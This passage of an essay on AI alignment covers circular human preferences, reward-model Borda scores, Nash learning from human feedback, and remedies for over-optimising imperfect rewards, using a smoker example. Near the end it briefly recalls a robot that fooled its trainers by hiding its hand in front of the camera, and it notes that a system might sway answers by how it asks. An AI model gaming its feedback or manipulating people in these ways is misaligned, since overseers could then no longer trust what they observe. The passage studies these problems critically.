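Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The scores would have to put A 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A, which is impossible. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that exact scores exist only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. The same test separated the consistent part of the smoker's preferences from the circular part. Passing it isn't enough, because if people tend to pick concise or familiar-looking answers without thinking, scores can represent that habit perfectly while ranking some answers in the opposite order to people's considered judgement.

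Training goes ahead whether or not exact scores exist. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what comes out. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often each one beats a randomly sampled alternative. In the example, the result depends on how often each answer turns up in the sample, counting a comparison between identical answers as a tie:

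| Share of A, B and C in the sample | A wins | B wins | C wins | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50% | 45% | 55% | C |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 55% | 50% | 45% | A |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 45% | 55% | 50% | B |

With equal shares, the model predicts an even split on every pair, so its predictions show no sign of the cycle. With unequal shares, the winner is whichever answer beats the most common one. Each person's opinions are the same in every row. A language model could produce these shares just by phrasing one answer in several ways, and Halpern and colleagues expect such near-copies to become more common as language models get more fluent.

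Optimisation then magnifies the accident. In the second row, C's score is only about 0.2 above A's. The standard formula for training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. If the chatbot initially gives A half the time and C a quarter of the time, training with β = 20 makes it give C about 97% of the time, although 70% of people prefer B to C.

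Many developers also reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority verdict before training. A 51% majority then counts as much as a 99% one, and the scores reflect how many comparisons each answer wins, which in this cycle is one for every answer.

### Policies that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed doing without scores. Their preference model takes two answers and predicts which one people would prefer, so it can represent a cycle. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

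π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′).

In the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if two such policies compete, neither can do better by changing.

Munos and colleagues compare the two methods on a population of three types. People of the first type always prefer the second answer to the first, those of the second type prefer the first answer to the third, and those of the third type prefer the third answer to the second. Otherwise they are indifferent. A slight change in who takes part has very different effects:

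| Shares of the three types | Reward training gives | Nash mix of the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3%, 33.8%, 33.8% | always the first answer | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% |
| 34.3%, 32.8%, 32.8% | always the second answer | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

The Nash mix therefore has the continuity that the reward-trained choice lacks. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always gives the answer with the highest Borda score can't reflect a lack of consensus. Halpern and colleagues add a welfare guarantee for when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how sharply people respond to differences in benefit. When η is large, the best possible policy gives people at most about η/2 times the average benefit of the Nash mix. That factor is five when η = 10, and no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee much better.

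Researchers have since extended the approach. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) turns the contest into a sequential game, in which one policy responds to the other's choice. In its example, three consistent rankings combine into a cycle, as the smoker's three considerations did. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash-style training to image-generation models.

Most of this work consists of theorems and invented examples, which don't show how often real feedback is circular or how much harm that does. Munos and colleagues did train models to summarise texts, but they used another language model to judge the summaries. They also suggest starting the preference model from a language model's comparisons. Chawla and colleagues found that such models give circular answers, which is a reason for caution.

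A Nash mix may also be the wrong answer for one person. If we treat the strengths in the smoker's cycle as margins of victory (abstaining over moderate by 3, moderate over carefree by 2, carefree over abstaining by 1), the mix is abstaining with probability 1/3, moderate smoking with 1/6 and carefree smoking with 1/2. Carefree smoking gets the largest share because moderate smoking, the only option that beats it, loses heavily to abstaining. For a chatbot that answers millions of people, variety may be a fair response to disagreement. But a smoker who asks for help would hardly want the system to choose at random, let alone to choose carefree smoking half the time.

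The method also doesn't protect anyone from the bliss drug. It counts only which option wins each comparison, so it ignores the size of the −20 as well as the size of the 100. If the two readings count equally, the drug and the weekend tie, and no policy beats always supplying the drug.

### What each remedy gives up

Both kinds of training usually penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. This is one of several ways to limit the effects of optimising an imperfect summary.

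| Remedy | What it gives up | What the person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each reading's score | very large benefits | how much one concern may outweigh the others |
| Go by the worst score | anything that one reading strongly opposes | which readings get a veto |
| Pick at random among good options | rare, excellent plans | how much risk to accept for better results |
| Stay near familiar situations | radical improvements | how much change is welcome |
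| Ask the person again | speed | which of their answers count |

Capping each reading at c keeps the drug from beating the weekend if c is below 39, because the drug scores c − 20 and the weekend scores 19. But the same cap would make a treatment that saves the smoker's life score no higher than a modest one. The cap also has to apply to each reading separately. Neth shows that making total value level off doesn't help, because the same option still has the highest total. Choosing the cap requires a meta-preference, since it determines how far one of the smoker's concerns can override another.

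The worst-score rule can choose differently when the scores change but the preferences don't. A utility function's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 40 to every score on the second reading describes the same preferences. The weekend then scores 10 and 49, the drug scores 100 and 20, and the rule picks the drug. Ranking options by the sum of their scores avoids this problem. A designer who uses the worst score has to decide what counts as equally bad on each reading and which readings to include. If the system included a reading on which every change in the smoker's life is a disaster, it would do nothing. Behaviour can't settle either question, so this remedy relies on meta-preferences more than the other remedies do.

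Quantilizing, the method behind Demski's recursive scheme, makes any option at most 1/q times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the pool. This limits very good outcomes as well as catastrophic ones. If one plan in a million would free the smoker from the craving, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. Demski likes that a system can use a smaller q, and so optimise harder, as it becomes surer of what people want. How sure it should be is partly a factual question, but facts don't settle how much danger the smoker would accept for a better chance of quitting.

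Staying near familiar situations keeps the system where the readings agree, but for someone who has smoked for twenty years, the familiar situation is smoking. A commenter on Steiner's post raised the similar problem that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner would trust a good system to consider the strangest possibilities and reject them. In less extreme cases, how far the system may move from the familiar depends on how much the smoker wants to change, which is also a meta-preference.

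The most direct remedy is to ask people again what they want. In a comment on Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that if a system can find out more about what people want, it is almost always a mistake to optimise its current best guess instead. Armstrong agreed. A related method is to stop optimising when things get worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward helped up to a critical point and then did harm. It also derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. Neth suggests that people could do this informally by switching a system off when they notice a decline, then giving it a better measure.

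That works only if people can tell. Smoking may take decades to cause cancer, and by then it is too late to stop optimising for pleasure. Steiner recalls an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, but the robot fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. A system might also change the smoker's answers by the way it asks. Even with an honest system, the smoker may give one answer in the morning and another after dinner. Someone has to decide which answer to follow, and that decision would be the smoker's own only if it were based on the smoker's meta-preferences.

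A designer could combine several remedies, using one to avoid strange situations and another to avoid obvious harm. Steiner thinks meta-preferences can't be handled by dividing the work this way, because people can have preferences about how the whole system works. The smoker might accept random choices about films but not about medicine, or want a cap on every concern except their children's safety. Steiner observes that people can easily adjust the settings of most methods for avoiding large effects, but no setting turns one method into a completely different one.
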